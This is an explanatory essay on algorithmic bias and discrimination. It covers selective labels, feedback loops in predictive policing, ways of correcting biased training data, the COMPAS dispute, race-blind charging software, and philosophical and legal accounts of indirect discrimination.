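| Reliable borrowers in the lender's file | 80 | 40 |
| New cut-off | Above 40 | Above 70 |
| Approved, out of those in the file | 60 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Approved, out of all reliable applicants | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |

The two groups are treated exactly equally in the file, but among all applicants, a reliable white borrower is twice as likely to get a loan. A single cut-off of 40 would have approved 60 people in each group. The lender would have rejected that cut-off because it appears to favour Black borrowers in the file, approving all 40 of them but only 60 of the 80 white borrowers.

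Kallus and Zhou write that the old lender gave white applicants more "benefit of the doubt". They proved that if past decisions favored one group strongly enough in this way, an adjustment based on the resulting records will still disadvantage the other group. The proof concerns differences between the people in the records and the people the model will judge. If past decisions had filtered both groups in the same way, the adjustment could work.

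They also estimated the effect in New York. They trained a model on stops for suspected weapons and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. They then reweighted the records by race and police precinct to resemble the city's population, and estimated that the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

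These percentages depend on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom officers didn't stop, so they assumed that within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped were like the other residents in all the remaining features. Those features included the officers' reasons for suspicion, which would rarely have applied to an ordinary resident. The estimates illustrate how an adjustment can fail, but they are a poor guide to how many innocent people the model would have targeted.

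The reweighting also assumes that the recorded features account for any link between being stopped and carrying a weapon. Rambachan and Roth instead assume that officers act on relevant information missing from the file. A developer would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth before trying to correct for past selection, and can't determine that from the file alone.

### How predictions change the next records

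The models described so far learn from a fixed set of records. But once an organisation uses a model, the model's predictions affect which cases are recorded next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn, a standard device in probability theory.

A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

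Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so A has a two-thirds chance of the next visit. Over time, A's share of the visits settles at a value that depends on chance and follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting from one ball each, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black, A will get 75% of the visits on average. The police never learn that the crime rates are the same, because they collect most of their evidence in the area they already suspect.

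If the rates differ even slightly, in the limit the force sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B gets 52.4% of the new balls when it gets half the visits, and 90.8% when it gets 90% of the visits. The officer ends up going only to B because B's share of the new balls is always slightly larger than its share of the visits.

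An urn can take an extremely long time to get close to that limit. If we ignore chance, one that started with 100 balls of each colour would need about 3.5 trillion balls before B got 90% of the visits. The result for 10% and 11% is mathematically correct but is little help in predicting what a police force would see in practice.

The process speeds up when the areas differ more and when old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, because PredPol's software also relies on recent records. In simulations lasting 1,000 days, the force ended up sending its officer only to the area with more incidents, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would have sent the officer there 57% of the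 time.

#### Crimes that residents report

Residents also report crimes in places where no officer is present. If the force gives reports and discoveries equal weight, and both reflect the true crime rates λ, the share *p* of visits to area B settles where

*p* = λ<sub>B</sub>(1 + *p*) ÷ [λ<sub>B</sub>(1 + *p*) + λ<sub>A</sub>(2 − *p*)]

For the two Oakland areas, *p* is about 60%, compared with the correct 57%. Accurate reports therefore replace the runaway loop with an error of about three percentage points. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports don't eliminate the error, but here the reduction is more striking than what remains. In their simulations, however, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

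The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Its crime rates stay the same no matter how often the officer visits, but real patrols may discourage crime and leave less for officers to find.

Residents don't report crime equally either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's rates of victimisation and reporting. Two different forecasting models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was, so police who followed the forecasts would neglect those districts. The detection formula applies here too, with the victims' reporting rate as *d*.

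### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, is the best-known study of feedback in policing. It compared Oakland's police records with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income parts of the city as elsewhere, but the estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland.

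Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each area has a baseline rate of crime, and each recorded crime raises the predicted rate for a while:

predicted rate = μ + Σ θω*e*<sup>−ω*t*</sup>

Here μ is the baseline, *t* is the time since each past crime, θ determines how much one crime raises the forecast, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades. Police would give extra attention to the areas with the highest forecasts. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested that drug use was roughly equal across races. This part of the study contains no feedback and shows a model learning unequal detection from its records.

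To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in targeted areas by 20% and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair defence of the product, but it concedes that drug-crime records can reflect selective enforcement. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which published the study's summary, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. Few other crimes have such a measure. HRDAG also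 argued that any reasonable model would have produced similar predictions from the same records.

Others asked whether the survey was a fair comparison, since people don't always use drugs where they live. HRDAG answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors. That makes the estimate plausible for drug use but less so for offences an officer could have seen from the street. The simulated feedback doesn't depend on the estimate, because it would occur even if the original records were representative.

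The result depends on Lum and Isaac's assumption that extra patrols would find 20% more crime. Their simulation shows what the algorithm would do with that extra crime, but not how much more real officers would find or record, or whether their presence would prevent some of it. The Markup pointed out that the study used none of the predictions PredPol had given to police. A simulation can test whether a mechanism works and which assumptions it needs, but measuring how strong it is in a particular police force requires data from that force.

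### Tests in Los Angeles and Baltimore

The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An early version of PredPol's algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the other days. Officers didn't know who or what had picked the boxes. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

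*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when the algorithm chose the boxes with arrests on days when analysts chose them. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but those boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

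This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not immediately change the racial mix of arrests. It is much weaker evidence on whether the arrests were fair, since the analysts may have sent officers to the wrong places too. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests were biased to begin with.

The trial was also badly suited to detecting feedback. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so any change that one caused in the crime records could affect the other's next map. Each division's trial lasted eight months at most. The forecasts also relied on thefts and burglaries, which are mostly reported by victims, and the urn model predicts much weaker feedback for such crimes. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if police use arrests or discretionary offences instead. Two of the three researchers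 co-founded PredPol, so an independent trial would be useful, though the random choice of days limits how much their interests could have shaped the result.

Comparing an algorithm with the older method is still the right test for a police force choosing between them. Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to simulate PredPol's algorithm and two versions of hotspot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. One version used the past month's crimes and the other the past year's. Each day, officers had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, and the crimes they detected went into the data for the next forecast. The simulation ran for 300 days in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

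All three methods concentrated patrols more over time, so feedback isn't unique to machine learning. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average police presence in five settings, and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. The team warns that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of hotspot policing and could overtake it in a longer run. But in five settings, the one-month hotspot method had the fastest-growing racial gap in average police presence.

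In some settings the algorithms sent more officers to white neighbourhoods than to Black ones, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland. Feedback amplifies whatever differences the records and the patrols produce, so its direction can vary from city to city. But the simulation probably misses some bias against Black neighbourhoods, because it treats Baltimore's police records as the true pattern of crime. If officers had recorded a larger share of the crime in those neighbourhoods than elsewhere, the simulation would count a forecast that sent them back there as accurate.

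## Correcting the data or the model, and what each correction assumes

The Baltimore simulation used police records as the true pattern of crime, whereas Lum and Isaac trusted a health survey over Oakland's drug arrests. Anyone correcting a model similarly has to decide how far to trust the records.

### Two assumptions about a record

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what the record contains, such as a test score. Nobody can observe the first directly, so a fair procedure has to assume how the two are related. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the record is nearly accurate, so a gap between groups in the record reflects a real difference between them. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in whatever matters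 for the decision, so the gap is a distortion in the record.

The second assumption also has a moral version. A university may accept that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared, but decide not to penalize them for the schools they attended. The mathematics is the same for both versions, but evidence about preparation could refute only the factual one.

Suppose a warehouse's managers have rated 200 workers.

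| | Rated good | Rated poor |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 50 |
| Asian | 30 | 70 |

At least three situations could produce this table. The managers may have rated everyone correctly. Or 50 of the Asian workers may be good, but the managers rated 20 of them as poor, an error researchers call label bias. More ratings by the same managers wouldn't show which of these two explanations is right. In the third situation, the ratings are correct and half of the firm's 140 Asian recruits were good, but 40 of the good ones left for better jobs before anyone rated them. Researchers call this selection bias.

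If the ratings are accurate, promoting everyone rated good is fair, while promoting equal shares of each group passes over some white workers who are better than those promoted. If the groups are equally good and the ratings are biased, promoting equal shares is fair and promoting by rating discriminates. Friedler and colleagues conclude that no method suits both assumptions. Neither assumption holds if the record exaggerates a real difference, which is also possible. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that many disputes that seem to be about whether to treat individuals or groups alike are really about which of these assumptions to make.

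Outside evidence can give a reason to distrust the data. Friedler and colleagues, for example, cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for Black students than for other students. But this research doesn't show that the groups would score equally on a better test.

More detailed records can sometimes rule out a possibility. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented file in which some people have a favourable label.

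| Highest degree | Men with a favourable label | Women with a favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

If labelling errors depend only on a person's sex and true label, and these proportions are exact, then the men's labels must be correct. Random errors would have denied a favourable label to some men with doctorates or given one to some men with bachelor's degrees. So 45 of the 63 men deserve a favourable label. By the same reasoning, at most a third of the deserving women lost theirs, so no more than 15 of the 37 women deserve one. Label bias therefore can't explain the whole gap. But the file does fit a narrower assumption, that men and women with the same degree are equally deserving and a third of the deserving women got the wrong label. Favier and colleagues admit that their conditions are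 too strict to apply directly to real data.

### Four corrections

| Correction | What it needs | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better label | A recorded outcome closer to the real aim | Trains the model to predict that outcome | The new outcome is equally accurate for each group |
| Reweighting | Each person's group and label, and the right share of each label | Counts some rows more than others | The missing people resemble those in the file with the same group and label |
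| Known error rates | An outside estimate of how often labels are wrong in each group | Converts recorded rates into true ones | Within a group, errors don't depend on a person's features |
| Quasi-random assignment | Decision-makers who get similar cases but differ in leniency | Estimates the outcomes nobody observed | Assignment is close to random, and the pattern extends to cases nobody let through |

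#### Choosing a better label

Obermeyer's team changed the label from medical spending to illness. A quota for Black patients would not have had the same effect, because a hospital could fill it with fairly healthy people. Favier and colleagues make the general point that correcting label bias means changing the labels of the right people, which equal totals don't guarantee.

An accurate label can also mislead if it exists only for some people, as Rambachan and Roth showed with police searches. A developer therefore needs to know how people came to be in the dataset as well as what the label measures.

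#### Reweighting

In the third warehouse world, 30 of the 70 good Asian recruits are still in the file. The firm can give each of them a weight of 70/30, or about 2.33. Together they then count as much as the 70 poor Asian recruits, and good workers make up half of each group.

In the second world, the same weights also equalise the groups, but 20 good workers are still recorded as poor ones, and the model learns from those errors.

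The best-known version of the method, by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, adjusts both groups to the overall rate, which is 40% here. Each good white worker gets a weight of 0.8 and each good Asian worker a weight of 1.33. Favier and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming a particular selection bias, in which the file has too many good white workers and too few good Asian ones. In their simulations, the method did worse than they expected even against selection bias. They suspect that their type of model was less sensitive to the weights, but have no firm explanation.

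A Dutch case shows why the correction must suit the kind of error. The tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefit to audit, and thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. The model rated people without Dutch nationality as riskier, and its data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues suggest that the public may have reported foreign fraudsters more readily than Dutch ones, which would be selection bias. Reweighting could compensate for that bias, but it wouldn't help a parent wrongly reported by a neighbour and recorded as a fraudster.

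Blum and Stangl (2019) point out in *Recovering from Biased Data* that two errors can also hide each other. Suppose a quarter of each group are good workers, and the Asian group starts with 100 good workers and 300 poor ones. Two-thirds of the poor workers leave before the first appraisal, and managers rate half of the good ones as poor. The file then lists 50 good Asian workers and 150 poor ones. Good workers still appear to make up a quarter of the group, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the good workers are mislabelled.

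#### Known error rates

If police miss a share *m* of a group's offenders and wrongly arrest a share *f* of its innocent people, then

true rate = (recorded rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the earlier detection example, police caught 40% of the offenders in group B and wrongly arrested 1% of the innocent, so the recorded rate was 4.9%. The formula gives 0.039 ÷ 0.39, or 10%, which is the true rate. But if a faulty survey had put the detection rate at 30%, the formula would have given 13.4%.

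Without an outside estimate of the error rate, a developer can calculate one by assuming that the groups are really alike and attributing the whole gap between them to mistakes. Blum and Stangl do this in their model. The corrected figures can't serve as evidence that the groups are alike, because the developer assumed this to calculate them.

#### Estimating outcomes that nobody saw

When a judge detains someone before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or been arrested again. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimated these missing outcomes in New York City, where bail judges receive cases more or less at random. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants, because her cases resemble other judges' cases.

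No judge releases every defendant, but some come closer than others. Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct from 20% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 22%, and judges who release 90% see 24%. Extending this trend suggests a rate of 26% if judges released everyone. Baron's team used the same idea to estimate the risk to children in Michigan.

Arnold and colleagues also estimated how each feature differs between Black and white defendants who would behave alike if released. In a model that adds up weighted features, these differences produce the gap in scores:

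score gap = Σ (difference in the feature × the feature's weight)

If Black defendants had on average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave the same way, and the model added 4 points per conviction, the conviction count would add 2 points to the gap between the two groups' scores. The correction subtracts the average difference in each feature from that feature before training the model.

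A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected model removed this gap and reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. Arnold and colleagues attribute the improved accuracy to correcting for the outcomes missing from the records, so it doesn't show that equalising scores makes them more accurate. Leaving race out of the model is not a substitute for this correction. Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found discrimination against Black defendants in two models trained without data on race.

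This method has the advantage of estimating how the groups differ instead of assuming they are alike. But it takes the recorded outcome as given. Misconduct includes rearrest, so if police arrest Black people more readily, two defendants with the same "misconduct potential" may behave differently. The correction also uses each defendant's race, which may be unlawful.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

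A fairness rule limits which models a developer can choose, so it can't improve the fit to the records used for training. Many researchers have concluded that fairness reduces accuracy, but this follows only if those records are correct.

Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated people whose true labels were unrelated to their group, then changed some labels to disadvantage one group and trained models on the result. Fairer models were sometimes less accurate when judged by the altered labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary model when judged by the true labels. This advantage grew as more labels were altered.

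The simulation can look circular because it starts from a fair world and then rewards fair models. Wick and colleagues reply that a model that guesses at random is also fair, so the improvement in accuracy wasn't guaranteed. They also tested a case where the assumption of a fair world was false, using real reoffending data in which recorded rates differed between groups. Fairness reduced accuracy at first, and improved it only after they added a lot of label bias.

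Selection bias produced a different failure. When Wick and colleagues removed favourable examples of one group from the training data, two of the fair methods overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. Favier and colleagues explain that when many good Asian workers are missing from the data, Asian applicants look less qualified than they are. A model must apply a lower standard to Asian applicants to accept equal shares of both groups in that data, and it then accepts too many of them from the real applicant pool.

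A third method avoided this by checking for equal shares among people outside the training data. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, said a critical limitation was that these extra data already had to be fair.

Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness rule can recover the most accurate model under some conditions. Suppose that in both groups 75% of applicants with strong application forms would be good workers. The training data should include 300 white and 100 Asian applicants with strong forms, but 80% of the good Asian workers are missing. That leaves 15 good and 25 poor Asian workers, and a model that minimises errors in this data will reject them all, because rejecting them makes 15 errors and accepting them makes 25.

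Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects every Asian applicant must also reject every white applicant, which raises its errors on white applicants with strong forms from 75 to 225. Accepting applicants with strong forms from both groups is therefore the better choice, and also the most accurate rule for real applicants. The larger group's accurate records have kept the model from learning too much from the smaller group's damaged records.

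The result holds however severe the bias is, as long as the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. It also assumes that the two groups have equal shares of good workers, that the larger group's records are accurate, and that favourable examples go missing or get the wrong label regardless of their features. Kallus and Zhou's lender broke the last assumption by turning away reliable Black borrowers with middling scores and keeping those with high ones, which is why equal opportunity failed there. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data if the most accurate model is itself fair and meets certain other conditions.

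Some economists would not change how the model is trained. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that a planner who cares about equity should train the same model as one who doesn't, because even biased data contain useful information. Favier and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about the simple biases they study. Correcting the scores for these biases never changes the order of people within a group, so it has the same effect as setting a different cut-off for each group. But the developer can't choose the cut-offs without knowing which bias is present.

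### The dispute over COMPAS

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply the argument about accuracy to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics warn that fairness rules would lead courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these critics count errors using rearrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily, a model that predicts rearrest less well may predict crime just as well or better. They also use causal methods to estimate racial bias in COMPAS, and conclude that models of this kind worsen the bias already in their data.

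Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's logic is sound, but the COMPAS data can't show that a fairer model would predict crime better, because the data record rearrests rather than crimes. They say that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes. A lack of figures isn't evidence of equal rates, so their conclusion depends on an assumption close to "we're all equal". For some crimes, it is even unclear whether arrest data overstate or understate Black people's share of offending, since Fogliato's team found that police arrested a smaller share of Black violent offenders than of white ones.

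An estimate of racial bias in the scores also depends on which facts about defendants the researcher controls for. The news organisation ProPublica, which published the COMPAS data, found that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history. Controlling for criminal history assumes that a prior conviction is equally informative about Black and white defendants. Arnold's team found otherwise in New York, where Black defendants were significantly more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

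Suppose a score consists of 10 points for each prior conviction, and that among equally risky defendants Black people average three convictions and white people two. A researcher who compares defendants with the same number of convictions will find no racial gap in scores, while one who compares equally risky defendants will find an average gap of 10 points. Controlling for criminal history can therefore hide bias that earlier policing introduced into the score.

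An estimate that holds criminal history equal can also mislead in the other direction. If the data record only the number of prior offences, but the score also reflects their seriousness, a difference in seriousness could look like an effect of race. The estimate may give some information about direct discrimination by the score, but it could be well above or below total discrimination.

### Race-blind charging

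Another approach is to remove information about race before anyone makes a decision. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police report with race, names and skin colour blacked out. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) developed bc2, software that uses a language model to black out these details, and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

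In a sample of 1,067 reports from across the United States, 3.3% of the narratives still contained at least one item that the law required bc2 to remove. But a report can reveal a person's race without stating it. Walia and colleagues had another language model rate the racial cues in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. They measured success by how often a random non-white person was ranked as less likely to be white than a random white person from the same county.

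| Information available | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82.1% |
| After removing what the law requires | 70.2% |
| After removing what bc2 targets | 62.7% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 52.9% |

If we treat the last row as the unavoidable minimum, about 59% of the racial signal remains after the legal rule is applied and 34% remains after bc2. The bc2 software removes more mainly because it also redacts addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and eye colour. These figures assume that the redaction works perfectly, and an experienced local prosecutor may be better or worse than a language model at guessing race.

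Hiding a suspect's race may not stop a prosecutor from assuming it. Walia and colleagues warn that in a county where most people arrested are Black, prosecutors might imagine every suspect as Black and treat them all more harshly. Earlier research on whether prosecutors discriminate in charging is mixed. The team has completed a randomised trial of how blinding affects prosecutors' decisions, but the paper doesn't report the results.

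Even perfect redaction would leave the police officer's account in place. If officers describe the same behaviour as more threatening when the suspect is Black, a prosecutor who can't see the suspect's race won't know that the harsher description needs correcting. Race-blind charging therefore relies on the rest of the report describing what happened fairly.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the opposite approach, which is to include race in the model's inputs. Suppose teachers write weaker reference letters for Black students than their later college grades justify. A model can learn this pattern and adjust its predictions only if it has data on race, so withholding race would preserve the teachers' bias.

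### Changing the model or the institution

Correcting a model does not change the institution that produced its data. The warehouse could find and promote the 20 good workers whom its managers had rated as poor, and still leave the same managers in charge of next year's ratings.

Kleinberg and colleagues reply that discrimination is easier to find and alter in a model than in human decisions. A manager may lie about why he rejected someone, or may not know. With a model, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also examine the training data, the features and the outcome the developers chose to predict, and work out how much each contributes to a gap between groups.

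A model can also reduce harm even if the wider institution stays the same. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that New York could in principle jail 42% fewer people before trial, with no increase in crime, if a model chose whom to detain. Black and Hispanic people would benefit most, since they made up nine-tenths of those in jail. The problem of selective labels affects this estimate, as it does the New York estimates by Arnold's team.

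The reply is persuasive about finding discrimination but only partly answers the objection. An investigation may show that the gap comes from unequal schools or from refusals by earlier employers. The firm could then adjust its model to compensate the applicants, but this would not change how the schools or the other employers act.

Kleinberg and colleagues also say their claim depends on regulation. Developers would have to keep the training data and every component of the model, and let investigators examine and experiment with them. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

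## Whether an unintended disparity counts as discrimination

Suppose the warehouse's new managers train a hiring model on the decisions of the former manager, who refused to hire Asians. The new managers have nothing against Asians and leave ethnicity out of the data, but the model still gives low scores to applicants from the south of the town, where most Asian residents live. Whether the firm is now discriminating depends on what makes discrimination wrong, and philosophers, courts and governments disagree about that.

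### Attitude, harm or meaning

*Against 'institutional racism'* (Matthew, 2022) explains the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia's view that racism is ill will toward people because of their race, or disregard for their welfare for that reason. On this view, an institution becomes racist when such attitudes shape its aims, rules or working assumptions, as they did under apartheid. This explains why people condemn a bigot more harshly than someone who makes an honest mistake.

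On Garcia's account, the warehouse model could be racist, because it copies decisions shaped by the former manager's hostility. But suppose the firm had hired few Asians only because it relied on employees' recommendations, and nobody had thought about the effect. The training data could be the same without any ill will behind it, so someone who had only the data could not tell whether the model was racist in Garcia's sense.

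Attitudes can also show after a rule is adopted. Matthew suggests that an employer who innocently adopts a neutral rule may still be racist if his reaction to its effects depends on who suffers. If the warehouse's managers would fix the model within a week if white applicants lost out, but leave it alone when Asian applicants do, their indifference is a kind of disregard.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. An applicant loses the same job whether the manager rejects him out of hatred or to protect sales, so it is odd to make the wrong depend on the manager's state of mind. The usual objection is that some discrimination seems wrong even when it does no harm, as when a bigot rejects someone who then finds a better job elsewhere.

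On a harm account, we can condemn the warehouse model without examining anyone's attitudes, but we need something to compare it with. Suppose that out of 100 able Asian applicants, the former manager would have hired none, the model hires 10, and an open competition would hire 20. The model helps Asian applicants compared with the manager and harms them compared with the competition. The open competition seems the right comparison for judging fairness, but that doesn't follow from the idea of harm.

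Deborah Hellman, an American legal philosopher, argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that wrongful discrimination demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. Seating Black and white pupils on opposite sides of a school hall is demeaning because of the history of segregation, even if the seats are equally good and the head teacher means no insult. Seating pupils by surname demeans nobody. The program at St George's, which took points off applicants with non-European names, fits this account well, but a small deduction for a postcode is harder to call demeaning.

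Hellman's later essay on indirect discrimination, published in 2018, better explains what is wrong with the warehouse model. She argues that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice. An insurer that charges a woman more because her husband beats her may have assessed the risk correctly, but it makes the wrong done to her worse. The warehouse similarly compounds the injustice to Asian applicants whom the former manager had shut out.

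### Can effects alone make an institution racist?

The philosopher Tommie Shelby distinguishes two kinds of institutional racism. Racism is intrinsic when it lies in an institution's goals, rules or procedures, and extrinsic when a race-neutral policy disproportionately harms a racial group that is already unfairly disadvantaged. Matthew accepts the first as a kind of institutional racism but rejects the second, at least when it rests on disparate impact.

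Matthew objects that such an account ignores why a disparity arose. A disparity can come from geography, culture or differences in age, since older workers have more experience. Defenders can reply that only disparities that perpetuate an earlier injustice count as discrimination. Matthew answers with the example of Sally, who goes from a bad primary school to an excellent secondary school and falls behind because its standards are high. The secondary school perpetuates the injustice of her early education, but it isn't clear that it treats her unjustly by teaching and marking everyone the same way.

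This is a problem for any claim that perpetuating injustice is always unjust. It is less of a problem for Hellman, who says only that there is a reason to avoid perpetuating injustice, and that other reasons can outweigh it. The secondary school has a good reason for its standards, but the warehouse has no comparable reason to copy a manager who turned away able workers.

Matthew's main objection is that disparate impact doesn't explain what makes an institution racist. He imagines an asteroid that destroys a poor neighbourhood where most residents belong to one racial group. The result is bad and racially unequal, but nobody would call it racism. Shelby's definition already excludes this case, because an asteroid strike isn't an institution's policy.

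"Ban the box" laws are a harder case for Shelby's definition. These American laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, partly to help Black men find work. They seem to have widened the racial gap in employment instead, apparently because employers who couldn't see a record used race as a proxy for one. The laws fit the definition, but it would be strange to call them racist.

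Matthew still accepts that, given a history of oppression, present inequality should concern us by default, and he thinks discrimination by individuals remains widespread. So he could want the warehouse to change its model as much as Shelby would. They would disagree about whether to call the firm racist, a word that normally implies blame.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger thinks that focusing on blame misses the cause. In her example, Lisa and Larry earn the same, are equally capable of housework and childcare, and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a child, but only Lisa can take paid leave. She becomes the main carer and later chooses flexible hours, while Larry's salary and his power in the relationship grow. Changing either partner's attitudes would not have prevented this, because the leave policy determined who stayed home with the child.

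Matthew replies that a different version of the story supports the opposite conclusion. If the employer offered leave to both parents and Larry refused it because he thinks childcare is women's work, his attitude would be the cause. That is true, but it shows only that attitudes are the cause in some cases and not in others. Matthew is more persuasive against people who define "structural racism" as racial inequality and then use it to explain that inequality.

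The warehouse model is closer to Haslanger's example, because its bias comes from old decisions and from where people live, not from the present managers' attitudes. But somebody could choose a different label, so the managers are still responsible once they know what the model does.

### Effects and intent in American law

American courts have given different answers under different laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned a power company that required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company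 because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court upheld a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., which Black applicants failed far more often than white ones. That case concerned the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the Court said that a policy violates it only if it has a discriminatory purpose. Knowing that a policy will have an unequal effect isn't enough to establish that purpose. In 1979 the Court let Massachusetts favour military veterans for public jobs, though almost all of them were men, because the state had not adopted the policy in order to exclude women.

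Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the warehouse's old rule of hiring only by recommendation can illustrate.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Recommendations let through 10% of Asian applicants and 40% of white ones, a ratio of one quarter.
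2. The firm can defend the rule by showing that it is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". It might have evidence that recommended workers stay longer.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the firm refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, such as advertising openly and giving every applicant a short trial shift.

None of these steps depends on what the managers think of Asians, and a gap alone does not decide the case. The test therefore fits neither an account that defines discrimination purely by attitudes nor one that defines it purely by harm.

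### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination", whether or not it is intended. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can justify the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives apply similar tests to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

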